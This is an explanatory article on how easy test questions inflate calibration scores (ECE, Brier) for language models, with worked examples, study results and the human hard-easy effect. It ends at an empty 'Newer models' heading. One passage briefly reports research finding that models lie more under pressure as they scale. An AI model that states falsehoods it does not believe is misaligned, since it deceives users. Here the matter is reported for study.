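# How easy questions inflate calibration and honesty scores for language models

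## What calibration and honesty scores measure

A language model is well calibrated when its confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer being correct, matches how often its answers are right. For example, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually report calibration as a single number for a whole set of test questions. That number depends on both the model and the questions, especially on how many questions the model almost never gets wrong.

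Suppose a model is 99% confident on easy questions and gets 99% of them right, but is 90% confident on hard questions and gets only 60% right. Its confidence on the hard questions is 30 points too high. On a test where nine in ten questions are easy, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy is 3 points, which looks excellent. The same model has an average gap of 27 points on a test where nine in ten questions are hard.

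Real models show gaps of this size. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on six sets of questions. For Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, stated confidence averaged 95% on SciQ, a set of science trivia, and 95% of its answers were right. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT-AR), its stated confidence averaged 90%, but 38% of its answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.04 on the trivia and 0.52 on the puzzles.

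### Where the confidence comes from

The several ways to get a confidence figure from a model do not always agree. The oldest uses token probabilities. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can take the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescale them to sum to 1, and use the figure for the chosen letter as the confidence. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, does this for questions in English and 16 African languages. The method needs access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold. It also fails when the model reasons in writing before answering. As Michael and colleagues point out, once the model has written that the answer should be C, the probability of the letter C is no longer very informative.

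The alternative that works with any model is to ask it for a percentage. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested an early variant in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, before any answer was proposed, whether they knew the answer.

Stated confidence depends heavily on the wording of the request, at least in small models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five models from the Qwen2.5 family for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with a two-point penalty for a wrong answer. The rank correlations between formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would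 mean identical order, which suggests that the formats don't measure one stable quantity. In the numeric format, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher, yet in about a quarter of those cases the model passed when given the choice.

A researcher can also measure a model's confidence by sampling several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the output, rather than using its stated confidence. Grimbly draws ten answers and takes the share that agree with the most common one, so seven matching answers give a confidence of 0.7. This scale is coarse, and a model that makes the same mistake ten times gets a confidence of 1.

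No single way of measuring a model's confidence gives the best calibration in every case. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probability in most of their comparisons. Grimbly found stated confidence worse calibrated on one test in African languages, but not on the same test in English. A calibration score therefore depends on both the model and how its confidence is measured.

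### How an answer becomes right or wrong

Every score also needs an outcome for each answer, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, as in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), which uses a second model to grade other kinds of answer. Graders of open answers often use a third label. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), a grader model marks short factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader is instructed to mark an answer as incorrect, rather than not attempted, if it denies that the person or event in the question exists and the reference answer names one.

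Automatic graders make mistakes, though perhaps not many. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic grades, and the checkers agreed with 195. All five errors were correct mathematical answers that the program rejected because of their formatting. Such errors make a model look less accurate than it is, and therefore more overconfident.

Refusals are a bigger worry, because a model may refuse mostly on hard questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a 200-question test and counts each refusal as a randomly chosen answer with 25% confidence. It doesn't drop refusals, because that would inflate the scores of models that refuse most often on hard questions. Michael and colleagues did drop responses they could not parse, along with 54 hedged ones, and then kept only the questions that every model had answered. That cut their law school puzzles from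 230 to 86.

### Three scores on five answers

Here are five answers from an imaginary model.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | correct |
| B | 0.9 | correct |
| C | 0.9 | wrong |
| D | 0.6 | correct |
| E | 0.6 | wrong |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of similar confidence, weighted by bin size. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

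$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number that fall in bin $m$, and acc and conf the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. Answers A, B and C share a bin with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 2/3, a gap of 0.233. D and E share one with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.5, a gap of 0.1. Weighted by three fifths and two fifths, the gaps add up to an ECE of 0.18. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The result can shift with the choice of bins, and practice varies: ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Grimbly uses fifteen that hold equal numbers of answers. Small differences between papers mean little for that reason.

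The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence $p_i$ and outcome $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

For the five answers, the squares are 0.01, 0.01, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.36. Their mean is 0.27, and a lower score is better. C, the one confident mistake, accounts for more than half of the total. A model that gave every answer a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25, slightly better than this one. The score is named after Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier added the squares for rain and for no rain, which gives twice the modern figure and a range from 0 to 2.

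The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. This is easy to check. If an answer is correct with probability $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The report affects only the first term, which vanishes when $p=q$. (A three-part split of the score over a whole test, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, develops the same idea.)

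AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, that is, how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting one half. With $n_1$ correct answers and $n_0$ wrong ones,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1n_0}\sum_{i\ \mathrm{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \mathrm{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\Bigr)$$

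where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Three correct answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. A and B each beat E. A and B each tie with C, D ties with E, and D loses to C. Two wins and three ties give 3.5 out of 6, or 0.58, a little above the 0.5 of pure chance. Only the order matters. Halving every confidence in the table would leave the AUROC where it is and change both of the other scores.

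### Right 30% of the time

In Grimbly's example, a model answers 30% of questions correctly and reports 30% confidence on every one. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because every comparison between a correct and a wrong answer is a tie, and so its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

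Brier's paper gives the same example with rain in place of right answers. It rained on three of ten occasions, and a forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The ten actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones, scored 0.095. The Brier score therefore reflects this difference, which ECE does not, though the total alone does not show where the difference came from.

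The opposite failure, poor calibration with useful ranking, appeared in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. Thirteen were dropped after an audit. The model's average confidence on the other 87 was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for always answering 50%. The model did tend to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it solved, with an AUROC of 0.714, though this estimate is rough because there were only nine successes. A mathematician could have used the probabilities to decide which conjectures to try first, but would have been badly misled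 by taking them at face value.

### Accuracy, calibration, truthfulness, honesty

A model can be well or poorly calibrated at almost any accuracy, which is the share of its answers that are correct. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 answered 98% of a set of reading questions correctly but stated an average confidence of only 76%, for an ECE of 0.22. When it had to predict ages at death within a given margin, it was right only about 54% of the time but was far better calibrated, with an average stated confidence of 54% and an ECE of 0.03.

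Truthfulness means making few false statements. A model can achieve this by answering correctly or by declining to answer. A model that answers only 10 of 100 questions, all correctly, and declines the rest has made no false statements.

An honest model does not assert what it believes is false. If a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, it is honest but wrong when it answers "Sydney". Answering "Canberra" to please a user would be dishonest, even though the answer is correct. Whether models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition, in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to mislead. A lie is then a statement that differs from that belief, made so that someone will accept it as true.

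Ren and colleagues argue that, by that definition, many supposed tests of honesty mostly measure accuracy. Their example is a 2023 evaluation by Anthropic that treated honesty as "providing accurate and factual information". A model could improve on such a test just by learning more facts. Across 27 models, they found that accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60).

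A model can be overconfident without being dishonest. If it assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time, it may be faithfully reporting an internal confidence that is too high.

### What makes a question easy

In scoring, a question is easy if the model being tested answers it correctly with probability close to 1, however hard people find it. The definition depends on the model because the same question can be easy for one model and hard for another. Of the 86 law school puzzles, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 36% and o3 solved 97%. ECE fell from 0.50 for GPT-4o to 0.15 for o3. Average confidence hardly changed, from 86% to 82%, so nearly all of that improvement came from getting more puzzles right.

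One correct answer does not show that a question is easy, since a blind guess among five options is right one time in five. Grimbly therefore rates the difficulty of each English question by how often up to 5,226 other models got it wrong. This is a sensible proxy, but it measures difficulty for models in general, and a particular model may have its own strengths and gaps.

As models improve, more of the questions in a fixed test set become easy for them. On SciQ, ten of the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested scored above 94%, and even the smallest reached 91%. Publishing a test set speeds this up because its answers can end up in training data, which Michael and colleagues note has probably happened with sets like SciQ.

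The gap between confidence and accuracy returns on newer, harder tests. *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions drawn from many languages and cultures, found that most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when their confidence was above 90%. GPT-5.2-high had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 34 points, and Qwen3-Next reached 68. The spread is even wider in mathematics, where *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) reports ECEs from 1.8 points for Qwen3-4B on grade-school word problems to 89.9 for Llama-3.1-8B on a competition for strong high-school students. These two figures come from different models, so the difference can't be attributed to the questions alone.

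### Why weather forecasters met the problem first

Meteorologists had been arguing about how to score forecasts for more than half a century when Brier wrote in 1950, and they forecast for places that differ widely in how predictable they are. If it rains on one summer day in a hundred in Los Angeles, a forecaster who always predicts a dry day will be right 99% of the time, as Northern Vermont University's teaching page *The "Climatology" Technique* explains. An online guide to forecast verification hosted by CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, similarly describes a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as high in quality but low in value. Forecasters therefore distinguish accuracy from skill, which is the improvement over a simple reference forecast such as the long-run average. But skill scores can also depend on the mix of cases. Hamill and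 Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed that common scores can indicate skill where none exists when they pool places where the event is common with places where it is rare. In a test of a language model, the event is a correct answer, which is far more common among easy questions than among hard ones.

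## How easy questions dilute calibration error and the Brier score

Take a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and gets a share $a$ of its answers right. All the answers fall in one bin, so ECE is just the distance between $a$ and $q$. In the Brier score, each right answer contributes $(1-q)^2$ and each wrong one $q^2$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, a paper about comparing models at matched accuracy, write the two results as

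$$\mathrm{ECE}=|a-q|,\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2=q^2+a(1-2q)$$

Suppose the model gives every answer a confidence of $q = 0.9$. If it gets 60% of the questions right, its ECE is 0.30 and its Brier score is 0.33. On easier questions, where it gets 80% right, its ECE falls to 0.10 and its Brier score to 0.17, although its confidence is unchanged. At 90% accuracy, ECE reaches 0. Above that, the model is underconfident and ECE rises again, to 0.10 when every answer is right, while the Brier score keeps falling, to 0.01.

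With $q=1$, both scores reduce to $1-a$, so a model that gave every answer 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.03 on a test where it got 97% right. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce "deceptively low values" of ECE when accuracy is high.

Few models give every answer exactly the same confidence, but the effect doesn't depend on that. Suppose instead that right answers get an average confidence $\mu_1$ and wrong ones $\mu_0$, whatever the accuracy. Yang and colleagues show that if the model is overconfident in every bin, then

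$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mu_0-a(1-\mu_1+\mu_0)$$

If a model's confidence averages 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, its ECE is 0.31 at 60% accuracy and 0.13 at 80%. This model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some degree, and easier questions lower its ECE almost as much as they do for the model that always gives 90%.

How much confidence changes with difficulty depends on the model. Michael and colleagues measured this with their age-at-death questions, whose difficulty they set by widening or narrowing the permitted margin. When the margin grew from one year to 20, the models' average confidence rose 46 points, from 34.2% to 80.5%, while their true chance of being right rose 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%. For each model, they also computed how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope near 1 means that confidence hardly responds to difficulty, and a slope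 near 0 means that it changes about as much as accuracy does. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1, and it averaged 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. A fixed confidence therefore describes some chat models very well and reasoning models badly, at least on a task where the question states the margin and so indicates how hard it is.

### The two-group example

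Real tests mix questions of different difficulty. The two-group example returns to the model that is well calibrated on easy questions (confidence and accuracy both 0.99) and overconfident on hard ones (confidence 0.90, accuracy 0.60). If a share $h$ of the questions is hard and the two groups fall in separate bins, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=(1-h)\,|0.99-0.99|+h\,|0.60-0.90|=0.30\,h$$

$$\mathrm{Brier}=(1-h)\times 0.0099+h\times 0.33$$

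The 0.0099 and 0.33 are the Brier scores of the two groups taken alone.

| Share of hard questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.600 | 0.30 | 0.330 |
| Half | 0.795 | 0.15 | 0.170 |
| One tenth | 0.951 | 0.03 | 0.042 |

The model behaves the same way on hard questions in every row. When 100 of 1,000 questions are hard, it gets 49 wrong, 40 of them hard. The 900 easy questions add nothing to the calibration error, but they increase the number of questions it is averaged over from 100 to 1,000. The hard questions also produce 33.0 of the 41.9 points of squared error in the Brier score, or 79%, but dividing the total by 1,000 gives a score of 0.0419, which looks small.

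The choice of bins hardly matters here. Some schemes would put 0.90 and 0.99 in the same bin, which would have an average confidence of 0.981 and an accuracy of 0.951, so the gap would still be 0.03. Separate and shared bins give the same result because the model is never underconfident. If it were underconfident on the easy questions, that would partly cancel its overconfidence on the others in a shared bin.

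### What "ECE below 0.05" leaves out

Researchers judge calibration by fixed cut-offs. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) describes a recalibration method as satisfactory, with average ECE below 5% on most benchmarks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) is looser and counts an ECE above 0.2 as high miscalibration.

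The two-group model meets the 0.05 standard whenever fewer than one question in six is hard. It counts as highly miscalibrated under the 0.2 rule only when more than two thirds are hard. If one tenth of a test's questions are hard, a model that is well calibrated on the rest could be 49 points overconfident on every hard question and still score below 0.05. Interpreting a cut-off therefore requires knowing the mix of easy and hard questions in the test.

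On a sufficiently easy test, overconfidence cannot push ECE above the 0.05 limit. Confidence never exceeds 1, so a model with accuracy $a$ that is overconfident throughout can have an ECE of at most $1-a$, which is 0.04 at 96% accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) shows this ceiling on its plots of calibration error against accuracy.

Underconfidence can still push ECE above the ceiling, so a published ECE above it is evidence of underconfidence. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B chose the right option 95.7% of the time but had an ECE of 0.123. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.043 of that, so at least 0.08 must come from underconfidence. Llama-3.3-70B was slightly less accurate, at 95.0%, but had an ECE of only 0.039.

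A cut-off for the Brier score would have a similar weakness. Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024) point out in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores* that someone who always states the base rate $p$ scores $p(1-p)$. When 95% of answers are right, that person scores 0.048 without knowing which answers are wrong.

### Does calibration improve as models become more accurate?

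On a leaderboard, unlike in the comparisons so far, the questions are fixed and accuracy rises because one model is better than another. If confidence were the same for every model, the same arithmetic would apply and the more accurate models would have lower calibration error. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

An influential early paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), tested which safety benchmarks can be used to pass off gains in general capability as progress on safety. For calibration, it compared chat models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using the Brier score, computed over all the answer options, and root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. RMS calibration error is a relative of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and RMS calibration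 error only 20.1%. For base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants, the correlations were 98.6% and 2.5%. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern, with correlations of 98.5% and 15.2%.

Ren and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into a calibration term and a "refinement" term. For a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$, these terms are $(q-a)^2$ and $a(1-a)$. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence, while another is right 95% of the time and gives every answer 95%. Both have a calibration error of 0 by any measure, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0475. When models differ greatly in ability, the refinement term can easily dominate, and ranking them by Brier score becomes close to ranking them by accuracy. Ren and colleagues conclude that RMS calibration error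 is better for comparing models.

That advice doesn't solve the problem, because easy questions also dilute RMS calibration error, though more slowly than they dilute ECE. In the two-group example with separate bins, RMS calibration error is $0.30\sqrt{h}$, which is 0.30 when all questions are hard, 0.21 when half are, and 0.095 when a tenth are. A low correlation with accuracy across models on one exam is no evidence that a measure would stay the same if the exam changed.

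Other studies also found little or no link between accuracy and calibration error. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice sets and found a correlation of −0.21, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, the data are compatible with correlations from about −0.67 to 0.36. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* had earlier compared tasks rather than models and reported no noticeable correlation across the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on four question sets, estimating confidence from 50 sampled answers to each question. Base models that answered without written reasoning were nearly all well calibrated, and their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy.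 Where models were overconfident, their calibration error had little relation to accuracy beyond that imposed by its ceiling of $1-a$.

Yang and colleagues, however, found a clear link between accuracy and calibration. They compared stronger and weaker models in eight pairs on five question sets, for a total of 40 comparisons. The larger the stronger model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the weaker model's (correlation −0.67, 95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports a similar pattern among six models answering multiple-choice questions about code. The weaker models were overconfident, while the stronger ones were better calibrated or even underconfident.

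These results can be reconciled. The arithmetic predicts a link between accuracy and calibration error only when accuracy changes and confidence doesn't change with it. In well-calibrated base models, confidence rises with accuracy, so there is no gap for higher accuracy to close. The study by Yang and colleagues compares closely related models, such as the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, or the same model with more and less reasoning. Each pair may well express similar confidence, which would leave accuracy as the main difference. Chat models from many companies differ in how overconfident their training has made them, and those differences can hide the effect of accuracy. This explanation is an inference from the study designs, and the studies also measured confidence in different ways. There are also exceptions. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs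 With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Gemini 3 was the second-best performer with an ECE of 0.27, while Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated at only 41% accuracy.

Reporting accuracy next to ECE would at least show that a test was easy for the model, but not whether its confidence figures are useful. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took an image classifier that was right 85% of the time and replaced all its confidence figures with a single number, its average accuracy on a separate set of images. Accuracy stayed the same and ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, lower than with any of the standard corrections they tried, but the Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.275. The same thing happens with the two-group model when one tenth of the questions are hard. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.951 lowers its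 ECE from 0.03 to 0 but raises its Brier score from 0.042 to 0.047.

Chidambaram and Ge therefore want a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score reported alongside every calibration error, whereas *Safetywashing* seems to advise the opposite. The two recommendations suit different comparisons. When someone adjusts a single model's confidence without changing its accuracy, a worse Brier score shows that the adjustment made the confidence estimates worse, even if it lowered the calibration error. When models differ in accuracy, the Brier score mostly shows which one is right more often.

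### When the average is the right number

A developer could fairly object that there is nothing wrong with a diluted score. If nine in ten of the questions people ask are easy for the model, then 0.03 is the average calibration error they will meet, and a test made up entirely of hard questions would overstate it. Medical statisticians take the same view. According to the guide to calzone, a Python library for measuring calibration, ECE isn't meaningful unless the data reflect the intended population. The US FDA lists the library in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* and specifies a "representative dataset" as its input.

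The reply holds if the test questions are a fair sample of the relevant use, and if the average over that use is what someone needs to know. Public question sets seldom meet the first condition, since their authors choose questions for their subject or ease of grading. Even a fair sample of last year's questions goes out of date if people come to trust a model and start bringing it harder problems.

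The second condition can fail even with a perfect sample. Suppose nine in ten users ask the two-group model only easy questions, the tenth asks only hard ones, and all of them ask equally often. The average calibration error is 0.03, but the error is 0 for nine of the users and 0.30 for the tenth. The average might be enough for an insurer who covers every mistake at the same price, but it would badly mislead the tenth user and anyone who consults the model's confidence only when the answer is in doubt.

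## How underconfidence on easy questions cancels overconfidence on hard ones

In the two-group example, the model's confidence on easy questions is exactly right, so those questions only dilute its calibration error. Suppose the model instead states 90% confidence on every question, while still getting 99% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. It is now 9 points underconfident on easy questions and 30 points overconfident on hard ones. All its answers fall in one bin, so if a share $h$ of the questions is hard,

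$$\mathrm{ECE}=\bigl|0.90-(0.99-0.39\,h)\bigr|=|0.39\,h-0.09|$$

This is zero when $h=0.09/0.39=3/13$, or about 23%.

| Share of hard questions | Accuracy | ECE | Average gap, measured in each group separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One tenth | 0.951 | 0.051 | 0.111 |
| 3 in 13 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.138 |
| Half | 0.795 | 0.105 | 0.195 |
| All | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Cancellation can bring ECE to zero even when a test includes hard questions, which dilution alone can't do. It can also make ECE fall when hard questions are added to an easy test, even though the model's average error within the groups rises. This model would meet an ECE cut-off of 0.05 on any test where about 10% to 36% of the questions are hard.

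The ECE of zero is correct in a narrow sense, because the model is right 90% of the time over this mix of questions. But it misleads anyone who asks mostly one kind of question. A formula that adjusts confidence after the fact can't fix this, because the model states the same confidence for every answer. The Brier score does reflect the problem. It is 0.090, and would fall to 0.063 if the model stated 99% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones.

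Claude Haiku 3, an Anthropic chat model from 2024, nearly fit this pattern in the tests by Michael and colleagues. Its average confidence was 67.5% on reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and 67.4% on the law school puzzles, but it got 88% of the reading questions right and only 29% of the puzzles. On a test with 65% reading questions and 35% puzzles, its average confidence would have matched its average accuracy almost exactly.

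### The hard-easy effect in people

Psychologists knew this pattern in people long before language models, and call it the hard-easy effect. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in 1977, using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People were overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. The change came at about 80% correct, according to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*

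The 1977 study counted a question as easy if many participants got it right. Using the same answers to measure both difficulty and accuracy exaggerates the effect, so for the 1980 study Lichtenstein and Fischhoff fixed difficulty in advance. Each of their 500 questions compared two populations, distances or dates, and they assumed that a question was easier when the two numbers were further apart. They tested 12 untrained people, 15 who had earlier practised with feedback on their calibration, and eight experts, including themselves. The effect was still there. To measure it, they divided the change in confidence between hard and easy questions by the change in accuracy:

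$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\mathrm{conf}_{\text{easy}}-\mathrm{conf}_{\text{hard}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{easy}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{hard}}}$$

The ideal score is 1, and a person who always states the same confidence gets 0. Untrained people averaged 0.37, trained people 0.30 and experts 0.60. Even the experts, who had read the research on overconfidence, adjusted their confidence too little.

Over all 500 questions, the trained group was the best calibrated, and the experts were no better than the untrained. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted this ranking because it might depend on the test's difficulty. They estimated that each group's over- and underconfidence would balance at a different score, which was 78% correct for the untrained, 63% for the trained and 58% for the experts. The trained group got 67% of this test right, so it may have ranked first because the test's difficulty happened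 to put it near its balance point. A leaderboard that ranks language models by calibration on one set of questions can favor a model for the same reason.

### How much of the effect is noise?

Random error can produce this pattern without any bias in reasoning. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, treat a stated probability as a true judgment plus random error. Very high stated probabilities tend to include upward errors, so the answers behind them are right less often than stated. When they reanalysed three studies, the same data showed underconfidence if the analysis started from the actual probabilities and overconfidence if it started from the stated ones.

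The limits of the confidence scale add to the effect. On a question with two options, confidence in the chosen answer runs from 50% to 100%. Suppose someone's stated confidence is off by 10 points, up or down at random, but has to stay within that range. An answer that is 99% likely to be right then gets 89% half the time and 100% the other half, for an average of 94.5%, which is underconfident. A pure guess gets 50% or 60%, for an average of 55%, which is overconfident.

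Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, showed how hard the effect is to avoid. If $d$ is a person's accuracy on a test and $f$ their average confidence, overconfidence is $f-d$, and across many tests

$$\mathrm{cov}(d,\,f-d)=\mathrm{sd}(d)\,\bigl[\mathrm{sd}(f)\,\mathrm{corr}(d,f)-\mathrm{sd}(d)\bigr]$$

The hard-easy effect occurs when this covariance is negative, which happens whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Someone who states random confidence figures will show the effect. So will someone who reports the exact chance of being right on every question, because good luck on a test makes the test look easier and the person look underconfident. Merkle found that the effect disappears only when people are nearly certain about every question.

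The part of the effect due to luck is not a real error in anyone's confidence, so it matters how much of the effect remains without it. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed 130 sets of results from two-option questions. In the 35 sets whose questions were randomly sampled from some domain, overconfidence fell by 0.53 points for each point of accuracy gained. It fell by 0.72 points in the other 95, which they suspect contained too many trick questions. In 17 sets from their own laboratory, the figure was 0.63 before they corrected for luck and for the ends of the scale, and 0.20 afterward, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The real effect in people may therefore be small, though Juslin and colleagues warn that their corrections rest on assumptions built on other assumptions.

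### Six question sets and eleven models

The effect looks larger in language models. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues found that eleven models stated 88% confidence overall and were right 79% of the time. The averages for each set, calculated here from the study's figures for individual models, vary far more.

| Question set | Task | Confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
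| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 82.0 | 94.4 | −12.4 |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91.0 | 96.2 | −5.2 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 60.6 | 53.4 | +7.2 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92.4 | 82.0 | +10.5 |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers, about half of them false | 68.9 | 52.1 | +16.8 |
| LSAT-AR | Law school logic puzzles | 84.0 | 58.6 | +25.5 |

The overall figure depends on how much weight each set gets. With equal weights, confidence averages 80% and accuracy 73%, so the gap is 7 points rather than 9. A test split equally between SAT reading and BoolQ would show almost no gap, because 12 points of underconfidence would offset 10 of overconfidence.

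These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, and the comparison between them was not planned in advance. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the actual probability from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess $k$ with margin $r$, it is

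$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex and starting age lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. Difficulty is 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve. A 20-year margin for a man who is already 80 makes a very easy question, and a one-year margin for someone about whom the model knows only the sex makes a very hard one.

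This design scores each guess by its actual probability of being right instead of as a 1 or a 0. That removes the luck that affected the human studies, so a perfectly calibrated model would show no hard-easy effect. The preregistered plan was to mark each guess right or wrong, and the researchers list the change among their deviations. Ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%, close to the 56.8% that the best possible guesses would have averaged. Differences in calibration between those ten therefore come almost entirely from their stated confidence.

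On a test with equal numbers of questions with one-year and 20-year margins, the models' average confidence would be 57.4% and their average accuracy 50.8%. They would look about 6.5 points overconfident, despite being 24.6 points overconfident on the one-year half and 11.5 points underconfident on the 20-year half. On Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's measure, the models' sensitivity to difficulty is 0.56, near the human experts' 0.60, although the experts rated their confidence on a scale that started at 50%.

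Overconfidence rose with difficulty much more steeply in chat models (an average slope of 0.73) than in reasoning models (0.17), a difference hidden by the overall average. Stated confidence also followed the actual probability much more closely in reasoning models (a correlation of 0.94) than in chat models (0.48). The division is not sharp, however, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a slope of only 0.192. Without it, the chat average would be 0.84.

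Part of the reasoning models' advantage could come from memory, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had another model check every response for memorised figures, and it found strong evidence of them in 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Sonnet 3.7, also a reasoning model, had a slope of just 0.18 with strong evidence of memorised figures in only one of its 751 responses.

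Claude Haiku 3 shows how completely the two errors can cancel. Its slope is near 1, so it must have stated roughly its average confidence of 80% whatever the margin. If its guesses were about as good as the other models', it was about 70 points overconfident with a one-year margin and 12 points underconfident with a 20-year one. Its ECE of 0.267 equals the difference between its average confidence and average accuracy. That is possible only if average confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every bin, so the underconfidence on easy questions added nothing to the score.

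### Newer models

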